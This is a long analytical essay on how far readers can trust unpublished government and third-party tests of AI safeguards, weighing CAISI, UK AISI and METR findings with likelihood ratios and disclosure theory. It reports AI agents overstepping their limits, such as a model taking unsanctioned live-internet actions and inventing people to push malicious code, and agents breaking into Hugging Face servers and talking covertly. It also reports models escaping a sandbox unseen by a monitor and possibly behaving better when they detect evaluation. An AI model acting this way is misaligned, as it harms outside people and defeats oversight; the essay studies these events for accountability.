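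A better-funded tester can make more attempts to break a fix. A tester with a few people and a deadline may run the reported attack, see it fail and stop, while a larger team can go on to look for variants. Transformer's reporter found that many people rate CAISI's staff among the strongest technical talent in Washington, and their work on ChatGPT Agent, where they turned two apparently useless flaws into a working attack, supports this. But the developers' system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The simplest explanation is that CAISI's smaller team found less, though CAISI may have reported some vulnerabilities that the companies left out, or spent its time measuring capabilities.

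OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company that wanted weak testing would be unlikely to do this, though a well-funded federal tester might also benefit OpenAI if the tester's approval helped reassure customers or avoid stricter rules. Public funding is still better, because Congress can provide it without giving any developer control over the tester.

### The British testing accident

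UK AISI made a serious mistake despite its budget. In its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute disclosed that AI agents it was testing in July had attacked people outside the test. It had set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access enabled and the developers' cyber classifiers disabled. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

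UK AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July and so had continued for up to three days. The institute admitted that nobody was watching the test live. It also admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.

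The report appeared on 4 August, a week after the discovery. UK AISI probably had to disclose something, because the malicious code was on a public website and it had to warn the people affected. But it could have left out the admissions about live monitoring, the faulty prompts and the outdated risk judgement, which make it look careless and which outsiders could hardly have found out. UK AISI also said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the incident. This is good evidence that the institute is candid, at least about its own conduct.

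The incident is mixed evidence of UK AISI's competence. The team responded fast once it learned of the incident, then paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident took place in a capability test, so it does not show how well UK AISI attacks safeguards. The faulty prompts still matter because a similar error in a retest could make a fix look better than it is.

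About a month after this disclosure, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, more likely because of the White House policy than in retaliation. Anthropic and UK AISI continued to work together, and on 23 October they published separate analyses of the incident. Anthropic's was titled *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations also disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being evaluated. This public disagreement is evidence that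 the institute does not merely repeat the developer's view.

### Freedom to report

UK AISI is freer to publish than CAISI, but it does not publish everything. In December 2025, after two years of testing, it wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It has since published much more, including results that developers would not have publicized themselves.

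The study of 2 December, which UK AISI summarised in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), shows both the freedom and its limits. In one experiment, models tried to escape a sandbox (an isolated test environment) while a monitor watched their actions. 凤凰网 reports that 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. UK AISI named Anthropic's model next to this unflattering figure. The newest model in the study, which scored 32%, appears only under the code name DERWENT, and the institute did not disclose its developer.

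The most likely reason for not naming the product is that its developer had not released it yet. If so, the same limit could affect tests of fixes. The best time to test a fix is before users get it, which is when a tester may be least free to name the product.

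## How much an unseen result should change a reader's mind

Few people can attack Fable 5's safeguards for themselves. Everyone else has to rely on what philosophers call testimony, taking Anthropic's word for what CAISI's researchers concluded and the researchers' word for how strong the safeguards are.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight a bare assertion deserves. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley think a hearer has some reason to accept a statement even if he knows nothing about the speaker. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) leaves that dispute open, but points out that what the hearer learns about the speaker can matter a great deal. In one of its examples, a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone nearby call out the make and colour of each passing car. He has reason to believe the speaker until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.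 People who read about an unpublished test can't check the result either, but they can often find out something about whoever reported it.

### Likelihood ratios

The weight a reader should give testimony depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing the testimony if the claim is true divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false. If testers would have praised a fix whatever they found, the ratio is 1 and their praise is worthless as evidence, even if the fix is excellent.

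With an unpublished test, the reader sees only the announcement. How much it should change their mind depends on how likely the announcement would be if its claim were true and if it were false. Both probabilities have to account for everything that led to the announcement, including the developer's decision to publish. An admission therefore usually deserves more weight than a boast. OpenAI would be very unlikely to report that UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing if that were untrue, so readers can be almost certain that it happened. Praise is weaker evidence because a company would like to publish it whether or not its safeguards are good.

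To apply the likelihood ratio, the reader converts a belief into odds and multiplies the odds by the ratio. A belief of 60% is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Testimony with a ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 3, which is a belief of 75%.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader starts out 60% confident that a fix holds. A fix that holds passes the government's test 90% of the time and fails the other 10% because testers make mistakes, such as grading a harmless answer as harmful.

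Suppose the test is strict, so a bad fix passes only 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 fixes, 600 are good, of which 540 pass, and 400 are bad, of which 40 pass. Since 540 of the 580 passing fixes are good, news of a pass should raise the reader's confidence that a fix is good to 93%. If the test is lax and a bad fix passes 60% of the time, 240 bad fixes pass, and the same news should raise confidence only to 69%.

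Readers of a one-sentence verdict usually don't know whether the test was strict or lax. If they think each is equally likely, a pass raises their confidence to 79%. That is slightly less than the average of 93% and 69%, because lax tests produce more passes and a pass is therefore some evidence that the test was lax.

If three teams each run a strict test independently and the developer quotes only a favourable result, a bad fix has a 27% chance of passing at least one of the three tests (1 − 0.9³). A good fix is almost certain to pass at least one, so the quoted pass should raise a reader's confidence to 85%. All the tests were sound and nobody lied. The quote is weaker evidence than a pass on a single strict test only because the developer could choose which result to quote. With ten tests to choose from, the figure drops to 70%, about the same as for one lax test.

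| What the reader knows | Chance of this news if the fix is good | Chance if the fix is bad | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It passed a strict test | 90% | 10% | 9 | 93% |
| It passed a lax test | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 69% |
| It passed a test that may equally well be strict or lax | 90% | 35% | 2.6 | 79% |
| The developer quotes a pass from three strict tests | 99.9% | 27.1% | 3.7 | 85% |

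A reader's final confidence also depends on their starting confidence. A reader who starts at 20% and hears that a fix passed a strict test ends up at 69%, and one who starts at 90% ends up at 99%. The starting point should vary with the claim. Developers can usually stop a particular attack once they have the prompts, as OpenAI did with its own best jailbreak of GPT-5.6, so a reader can start fairly confident that a fix stops a known attack. The reader should start much less confident that skilled attackers will find no other way in, because UK AISI has often found one.

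### When silence is bad news

Often a developer changes a safeguard and no one publishes a verdict on the change. Economists have studied a similar problem in how buyers should interpret a seller's silence when he could describe his product.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. He may reveal as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later and hold him to his word. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven could have charged more by promising seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he prints the true number.

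*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", which means treating any missing data as unfavourable. The salesman then does best by revealing everything. Economists call this process unravelling. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that the firm with the best news discloses first, which makes silence look worse for every other firm. The firm with the second-best news then discloses too, and so on.

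In the invented example, suppose the test is strict and the developer would announce a pass but not a failure. A reader who is sure that a test took place can then infer failure from silence. Out of 1,000 fixes, 60 good ones and 360 bad ones fail, so the reader's confidence that the fix is good should drop from 60% to 14%.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers still withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One of his explanations, summarised in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), is that the audience doesn't know whether the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can pretend to have none, and a manager who really has none can't prove it. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) call this the "benefit of doubt".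 Milgrom recognised this gap in his own model, where the buyer can detect concealment, and suggested a way to fill it but did not pursue it.

In the example, suppose there was only a 50% chance that anyone tested the fix. Of the 1,000 fixes, 500 go untested, and 300 of those are good. Among the other 500, 30 good ones and 180 bad ones fail. The developer is silent about all 710, of which 330 are good, so silence lowers confidence only from 60% to 46%. A failed test therefore hurts confidence in the fix much less if the developer keeps both the test and its result secret than if it hides only the result.

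This gives readers a reason to want to know that a test took place, even if they never learn the result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers several levels of disclosure for outside reviews of AI developers, warns that a bare notice tells the public nothing about what a review found. That is true of the notice by itself, but readers who know that a result exists and that the developer is free to publish it can draw a conclusion from the developer's silence. In the example, knowing about the test accounts for the difference between 46% and 14%.

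This reasoning applies only when a tester is free to publish. A tester that must keep every result private is as likely to be silent about a good result as a bad one, so a reader's confidence should stay at 60%. CAISI was apparently in that position from June 2026, so readers can infer almost nothing from the lack of a CAISI report on Fable 5. Anthropic could choose what to publish, at least about its own tests, so its omissions are more informative.

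Some omissions are more informative than others. Nobody can calculate a block rate without counting the attempts, so Anthropic must have known how many attempts its 99% figure was based on. Readers therefore can't explain the omission by supposing that Anthropic didn't have the number. Grossman's buyers would assume that the number was small or that the attempts were easy to block. Anthropic also didn't say whether Amazon's researchers had tried their technique on the new classifier, but this omission is less informative because they may never have tried it, in which case there was no result to hide.

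Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only a few of the salesman's data. The salesman shows him the best ones, so the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst he has seen. Blog posts are also short, so a reader of Anthropic's post could reasonably suspect that any block rate it had for reworded attacks was lower than 99%. But Anthropic volunteered that the new classifier flags more harmless requests, which counts against the idea that it published only favourable results.

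Extreme scepticism would still be a mistake, because real companies keep quiet for reasons that these models leave out. According to the Duke slides, a manager may stay silent about fairly good news if it isn't good enough to cover the cost of disclosing it. A company may also be unsure what its audience wants, which is the subject of the CLS Blue Sky Blog post. Officials in June wanted a classifier that stopped everything suspicious, while programmers wanted one that didn't interfere with their work, so an exact figure for false alarms would have pleased one group and annoyed the other. Sometimes the person writing the post leaves out a result because they don't expect anyone to ask about it.

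Most readers are probably too trusting when results are withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of what they hadn't seen unless they got repeated feedback. The public gets very little such feedback on AI safeguards, because withheld results seldom come out later. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets for AI systems, also treats as often incomplete the process of unravelling, in which suspicion of silence pushes senders to disclose everything. According to the study, AI suppliers can highlight good benchmark scores while under-reporting safety risks.

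Both of the 1981 models depend on claims that buyers can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify with a scale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because it is unclear what "best" means. "Extraordinarily strong" is unverifiable for the same reason. In Grossman's model, buyers treat a claim that the seller won't guarantee as if he had said nothing. A statement about a named government body deserves more weight than that, because the body could object to it, but the model still explains why vague praise deserves less weight than a specific number.

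### What a layperson can check about an expert

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, others' assessments of the experts (including their credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The same evidence can also help a layperson decide how far to trust a single expert.

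Laypeople often can't follow experts' arguments, but Goldman thinks they can learn something by watching how experts handle objections. If one side keeps answering the other's points and the other side doesn't answer its points, the first side probably knows more. In October, UK AISI and Anthropic gave the public a chance to do this by publishing competing analyses of the July testing accident. CAISI's verdict on Fable 5 came without arguments, so nobody could object to its reasoning.

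Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it appears if they are not independent. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. When a second person agrees with a first, the reader multiplies the first person's ratio by a second ratio, which is the chance that the second person would agree if the claim is true divided by the chance that he would agree if it is false. Both chances assume that the first person believes the claim. A guru's blind follower agrees whether or not the claim is true, so the second ratio is 1, and any number of such followers adds no evidence.

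The news outlets that repeated the CAISI verdict were in the follower's position because they would have printed whatever Anthropic wrote. Ten articles containing the phrase "extraordinarily strong" are therefore no better evidence than one. CAISI's researchers had a better claim to independence because they tested the safeguards themselves, even if they heard Anthropic's opinion first. Goldman considers someone partly independent if they look for flaws in another person's view before accepting it. FAR.AI's test in July was more independent still, because its software attacked Fable 5 without relying on Anthropic's opinion of the safeguards.

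In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. If followers chose their guru because he had been right before, for instance, the size of his following would be some evidence of his reliability. This makes little difference here, since reporters quoted Anthropic because it was the only source for the verdict.

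Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs to show the effect of interests. Reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for reports sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could be innocent, for example if companies mainly sponsored research on their most promising drugs. Even so, a reader learns less from a company's good news when the company almost never reports any other kind. CAISI, like the nonprofit sponsors, has nothing to sell, but the public heard its verdict from the AI company.

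Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson in 2000 cannot check a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Verdicts on safeguards are harder to check this way. If someone publishes a low-effort universal jailbreak for Fable 5 next month, laypeople will know that the praise was wrong, or at least out of date. If nobody does, the safeguard may be strong, or the people who broke it may have kept quiet.

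Most of CAISI's evaluations are private, so outsiders cannot count how many of its favourable verdicts held up. When a result is not published, readers also have less evidence for judging the next one.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether laypeople can judge between conflicting experts by assessing their reliability. This concern matters less when readers only want to decide how much to discount a single verdict. They can discount it for an obvious conflict of interest even if they can't tell which of two specialists is right.

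### How a court would treat the verdict

American courts face a similar problem when a scientist testifies before a jury. From 1923, the test was whether the expert's method was generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made acceptance one of several factors, none of them decisive. Judges also consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, and whether there are standards for applying it. The current rule on expert evidence, as published by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, also requires the side that calls the expert to show it is more likely than not that the opinion is based on sufficient facts or data and reflects a reliable application of reliable methods.

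Readers can check some of the *Daubert* factors without seeing a test report. Because Fable 5 is on the market, outsiders can test its safeguards by attacking them, as FAR.AI did. But they can't repeat CAISI's test, and they can't refute "extraordinarily strong" until someone says what result would count against it.

A tester can also publish its standards while keeping its results private. UK AISI has published principles for evaluating safeguards, which let readers see what a sound test should include, though not whether a particular test included it. Outside experts could review a private test under a confidentiality agreement, and only their names and conclusions would need to be public. Nobody has announced such a review of CAISI's work on Fable 5.

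General acceptance can be partly checked from public sources. Red-teaming is standard practice, but there is no accepted scale for grading its findings. Anthropic wrote in the same post as the verdict that the industry had no consensus on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one.

The error rate matters most because it is the chance that a bad fix passes, and it is also the hardest factor to check. In the invented example, it accounts for the whole difference between 93% and 69%. Publishing a single test would not reveal it, and CAISI may not know its own rate. One way to measure it would be to give the testers some safeguards with deliberate holes, without telling them which ones, and count how many holes they miss. That percentage would be of little use to attackers, so a tester could publish it even if everything else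 stayed private.

A judge would probably keep CAISI's conclusion from a jury because it comes second-hand and without facts or data. A court must either admit an opinion or exclude it, and judges worry that an expert will impress jurors too much. Readers can be less strict and give weak evidence a little weight.

### The argument for giving it substantial weight

People rely on unseen tests all the time. Airline passengers board planes without having read a certification report, and they are right to. The argument for treating an unpublished government test of a safeguard in the same way has four premises:

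1. The testers were competent, so their test would probably have exposed a bad fix.
2. They were disinterested, so they would have said so if it had.
3. The developer reported their conclusion faithfully.
4. That conclusion is relevant to the claim the reader cares about.

If all four premises are true, a favourable announcement is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, so readers should become considerably more confident in the claim even though they can't see the report. Airline passengers also have a public record of crashes, which would show if certification were failing. Safeguards have no comparable record, so each premise needs its own support.

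A red team may find no serious problem because the safeguard is good or because the team was too small and rushed to beat it, so the testers' competence is open to doubt. CAISI has a fraction of UK AISI's money, and nobody has said how long it spent on Fable 5. The best evidence of its competence is its attack on ChatGPT Agent, which weak testers would be unlikely to manage by luck. But that attack, in 2025, was on an agent's software, while the 2026 task was to get past classifiers. The attack shows that CAISI had skilled people but doesn't show whether they had enough time in June.

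It seems fairly safe to assume that the testers were impartial, provided that Anthropic described their praise correctly. They reportedly praised the old safeguards as well as the new ones, which their department hardly wanted to hear. There is some reason for doubt because, by late June, senior officials wanted the dispute with Anthropic to end, and a good result would help. Anthropic also used the post to promise "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research", a valuable offer to a small testing body.

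That proviso is the third premise, and it is where an unpublished result is most open to doubt. Anthropic had two of its most important models at stake and did not quote the researchers directly. Its defenders can reply that inventing a finding would have been reckless, since the Commerce Department knew what its own researchers thought and could have reimposed the controls. That answers the charge of fabrication well, but it is a weaker answer to the suspicion that Anthropic overstated what the researchers said. If a researcher said in a meeting that the safeguards were very good for their kind and that the team had not had time to try everything, "extraordinarily strong" would be a generous summary, but the department probably wouldn't contradict it publicly.

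Doubt about the reporting also limits how much even a perfect test should change a reader's mind. Suppose there is a 20% chance (again an invented number) that the developer would have published the same sentence whatever the testers found. Then the likelihood ratio can't exceed 5, even if no bad fix ever passes the test, and a reader who starts out 60% confident in the fix should end up no more than 88% confident.

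If the claim is that the fix worked, the weakest premise is that the verdict is relevant to it, because the verdict also covers the old safeguards. One can reply that the government had known about Amazon's technique since 11 June, so competent testers would surely have tried it on the new classifier, and would have been less willing to praise the new safeguards if it had still worked. That is plausible, but it rests on a guess about what the testers did.

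Small doubts about the four premises add up. Suppose a reader is 95% sure of each one, the doubts are independent, and if any premise fails, the announcement is equally likely whether the fix is good or bad. The chance that all four hold is then 81%, and the strict test in the example raises confidence to 84% instead of 93%. If the reader is only 80% sure of each premise, the chance that all four hold falls to 41%, and confidence rises only to 70%.

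### What the Fable 5 sentence supports

Anthropic's sentence about CAISI supports some of the four possible claims about a fix much better than others.

CAISI's adjective most directly supports the claim that the safeguards as a whole are hard to beat, since that is roughly what it means. Given the doubts about effort and wording, a likelihood ratio of about 2 seems fair, which would take a reader from 60% to 75%. A ratio of 1.5 or 3 is also defensible, but 9 would be hard to defend without knowing that the test was strict. UK AISI's and FAR.AI's results for Fable 5 are better evidence on the same point. A reader who knows both already has a fairly good idea of how strong the safeguards were, so CAISI's adjective should change their estimate only slightly.

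The sentence is weak evidence that Amazon's technique no longer works. If CAISI's researchers had a 90% chance of praising the new safeguards when the fix worked and a 70% chance when it did not, their praise would raise a reader's confidence in the fix from 60% to 66%. Those two percentages are guesses, but they have to be close together, because the researchers also praised the old safeguards, which the technique got past. Anthropic's own block rate is more useful despite its missing details, because it measures how often the new safeguards stop the technique.

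The claim that close variants fail has even less support. Nothing in the sentence indicates that CAISI's researchers reworded the technique or tried it on other software, though they may have, as good testers would.

Praise for the old safeguards does support a different argument of Anthropic's, that Amazon had found a minor gap and not a general failure. If competent testers tried the launch version, knew about the bypass and still thought the safeguards extraordinarily strong, they presumably didn't think the bypass gave access to the model's most dangerous abilities. Their verdict is arguably more informative about the size of the gap than about the fix.

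An unpublished test result should hardly change a reader's mind about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because a test of the safeguards does not measure how much harm would follow if they failed. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on how much risk the public should bear in exchange for a useful model, and CAISI's researchers have no special authority to decide that.

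## When the developer reports someone else's test

Suppose the older pupils who test the maths tutor tell its developer that they got the answer in two of 40 tries on Monday's version and only had time to test algebra. The developer writes to parents that pupils tested the tutor and found it very hard to trick. The pupils might agree, but the parents don't hear about the two successes or the untested geometry, and they can't tell that the developer replaced Monday's version on Wednesday.

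Outsiders can rarely trace such changes in a real test, because they see only the developer's sentence about the result, as with CAISI's verdict on Fable 5. They can trace some of them in an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In autumn 2026, METR assessed how much faster Anthropic's research had become. This had little to do with jailbreaks, but the arrangement was similar, because METR saw private evidence and Anthropic controlled how much of it METR could reveal. In this case, however, METR published its own findings and described what it had to leave out.

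### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

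METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold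 confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and admitted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to hide.

On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's public statements on this subject from August. Anthropic had written in its risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR had also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

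"Less than two" correctly describes 1.97, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, so the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it had also written in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public learned of this only because an outsider had read both versions.

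### How a finding changes

A developer first chooses which result to mention. METR's main measurement, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gave a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. A company could have quoted 1.4 to sound cautious or 1.9 to impress investors without misquoting METR. METR published the whole range, but when only the developer reports a test, readers see only the number it picked. Even a developer that reports a bad result can make it hard to find, as OpenAI did when it left UK AISI's success against GPT-5.6 out of the six main points of its system card.

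The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly "as it was a year ago". It omits the original finding's restriction to well-specified tasks and its range from 1.3 to 3, and it replaces the 19-month period with a comparison to one year earlier. The Associated Press had no reason to flatter or embarrass Anthropic. Shortening the finding to one sentence was enough to change it, so a developer's loose paraphrase does not prove bad faith.

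A developer's summary can just as easily omit dates and configurations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its "July 15th models" were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic wrote only that METR agreed the risks were low, readers would probably apply this to whatever model they were using, including one METR had never assessed. They also wouldn't learn that the models METR did assess may have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's sentence about CAISI similarly omits the date of the test and the version of the classifier.

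A developer may also leave out the conditions of a test when citing it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, also examined the incident. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks.

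When members of Congress demanded information about the break-in, OpenAI pointed them to METR's and Redwood's assessments, among other documents, according to a follow-up letter from Representative Casar's office. The assessments may have been excellent accounts of the week they covered. METR called its investigation "brief" in the title, so anyone who opened it had some warning that it was limited. But a reader who hears only that two independent groups investigated will tend to assume that they could examine anything they wanted.

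### Approval rights

Some changes happen before the tester publishes, because the developer has rights over the text. These rights vary even for one tester. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the report but had no editorial control, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's copy of METR's announcement. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions.

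Anthropic had much more power over a METR review of another part of its August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that the company could redact any part of their text or veto its publication. They wrote that Anthropic made no redactions, that they changed no conclusions during its review, and that its feedback led only to minor changes. That is reassuring about the edits, but a tester who knows that the developer can stop publication may leave a harsh sentence out of the first draft, and no list of redactions would show this. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for future work, and the terms of the November assessment were narrower.

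Redactions can also be trivial. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the missing material, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist. He wrote that none of it had affected the conclusions. If METR had said only that its report contained redactions, readers could not have told this case from the one at Anthropic, where most of the best evidence was missing.

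METR wrote about its own work, and the question was how much of that text the developer could remove. For Fable 5, the developer wrote the text itself, and CAISI's researchers may not have seen it before it was published.

### What a declared redaction adds

METR's readers cannot see most of the best evidence, just as Fable 5's users cannot see CAISI's evidence. METR's readers are still better off, mainly because METR wrote its conclusions itself. In the invented example, the developer had a 20% chance of publishing the same praise whatever the testers found, so the likelihood ratio could not exceed 5. That limit does not apply to METR's main conclusions, because METR was free to share them. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement and impartiality, but they can form an opinion of both from its other work.

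METR's readers know that Anthropic removed evidence, what reason it gave, and that the conclusions rest heavily on that evidence. Anthropic therefore could not get the benefit of the doubt that helps the silent manager in Dye's model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an earlier risk report, similarly tries to mark the conclusions that non-public evidence influenced. Readers of the CAISI verdict don't know whether a written report exists, so they cannot estimate how much Anthropic left out.

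Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She describes the science of how people might lose control of AI as at an early stage, with no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. An outside evaluator therefore has few clear claims to verify. METR gave her argument some support when it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Other experts might interpret the evidence differently, but the redactions prevent them from examining it. Her objection is weaker for a retest of a fix, because the main finding can be a count of successful attacks.

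### What deters a misquotation

The simplest protection is a tester who can respond publicly to the developer's report. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report and prepared an updated review to match.

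A developer that expects this sort of review has good reason to quote carefully. CAISI apparently could no longer publish freely by the time it tested the Fable 5 fix, so any objection would have had to come from the Commerce Department. The department's power to bring back the export controls probably deterred the developer from inventing results, but it was a weaker check on generous paraphrasing.

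Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, also covers misleading statements made in connection with the purchase or sale of shares, including shares in private companies. It forbids both materially false statements and half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out. Courts usually dismiss complaints about vague praise because they assume that no reasonable investor relies on it, and "extraordinarily strong" alone would probably count as vague praise. The claim that CAISI's researchers agree is riskier for Anthropic because it is a statement of fact about what particular people think.

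An investor who suspected a misquotation would have trouble proving it. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, shareholders must explain in their complaint why a statement was misleading, and they usually can't demand internal documents until a judge has let the case proceed. If the test is secret, they usually can't get the tester's findings in time to write the complaint that requires them.

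Consumer law avoids part of this problem. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, can order a company to hand over documents before suing it, and need not prove intent to deceive. Its endorsement guides, which fit the case closely, let an advertiser paraphrase an endorser's opinion but not distort it by rewording it or taking it out of context. It is less clear that a post about a model's return counts as advertising. The FTC would also need some reason to suspect that the paraphrase was wrong, which it is unlikely to get if the tester keeps quiet.

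SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models, or about how they manage that risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. That is a small sum for such a company, less than the estimated $1.4 million worth of computing that OpenAI used to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would cover many loose paraphrases. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but may not include attacks by a hacker who uses the model as a tool. An exaggerated claim about a cyber safeguard might therefore not break this law.

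### The OpenAI dismissals

When a tester can't disclose its findings, the developer's employees may be the only other people who know them. These employees also explain the systems to testers. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely employees can do this.

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and that Balesni had also worked on it. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and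 that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed that the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its interests.

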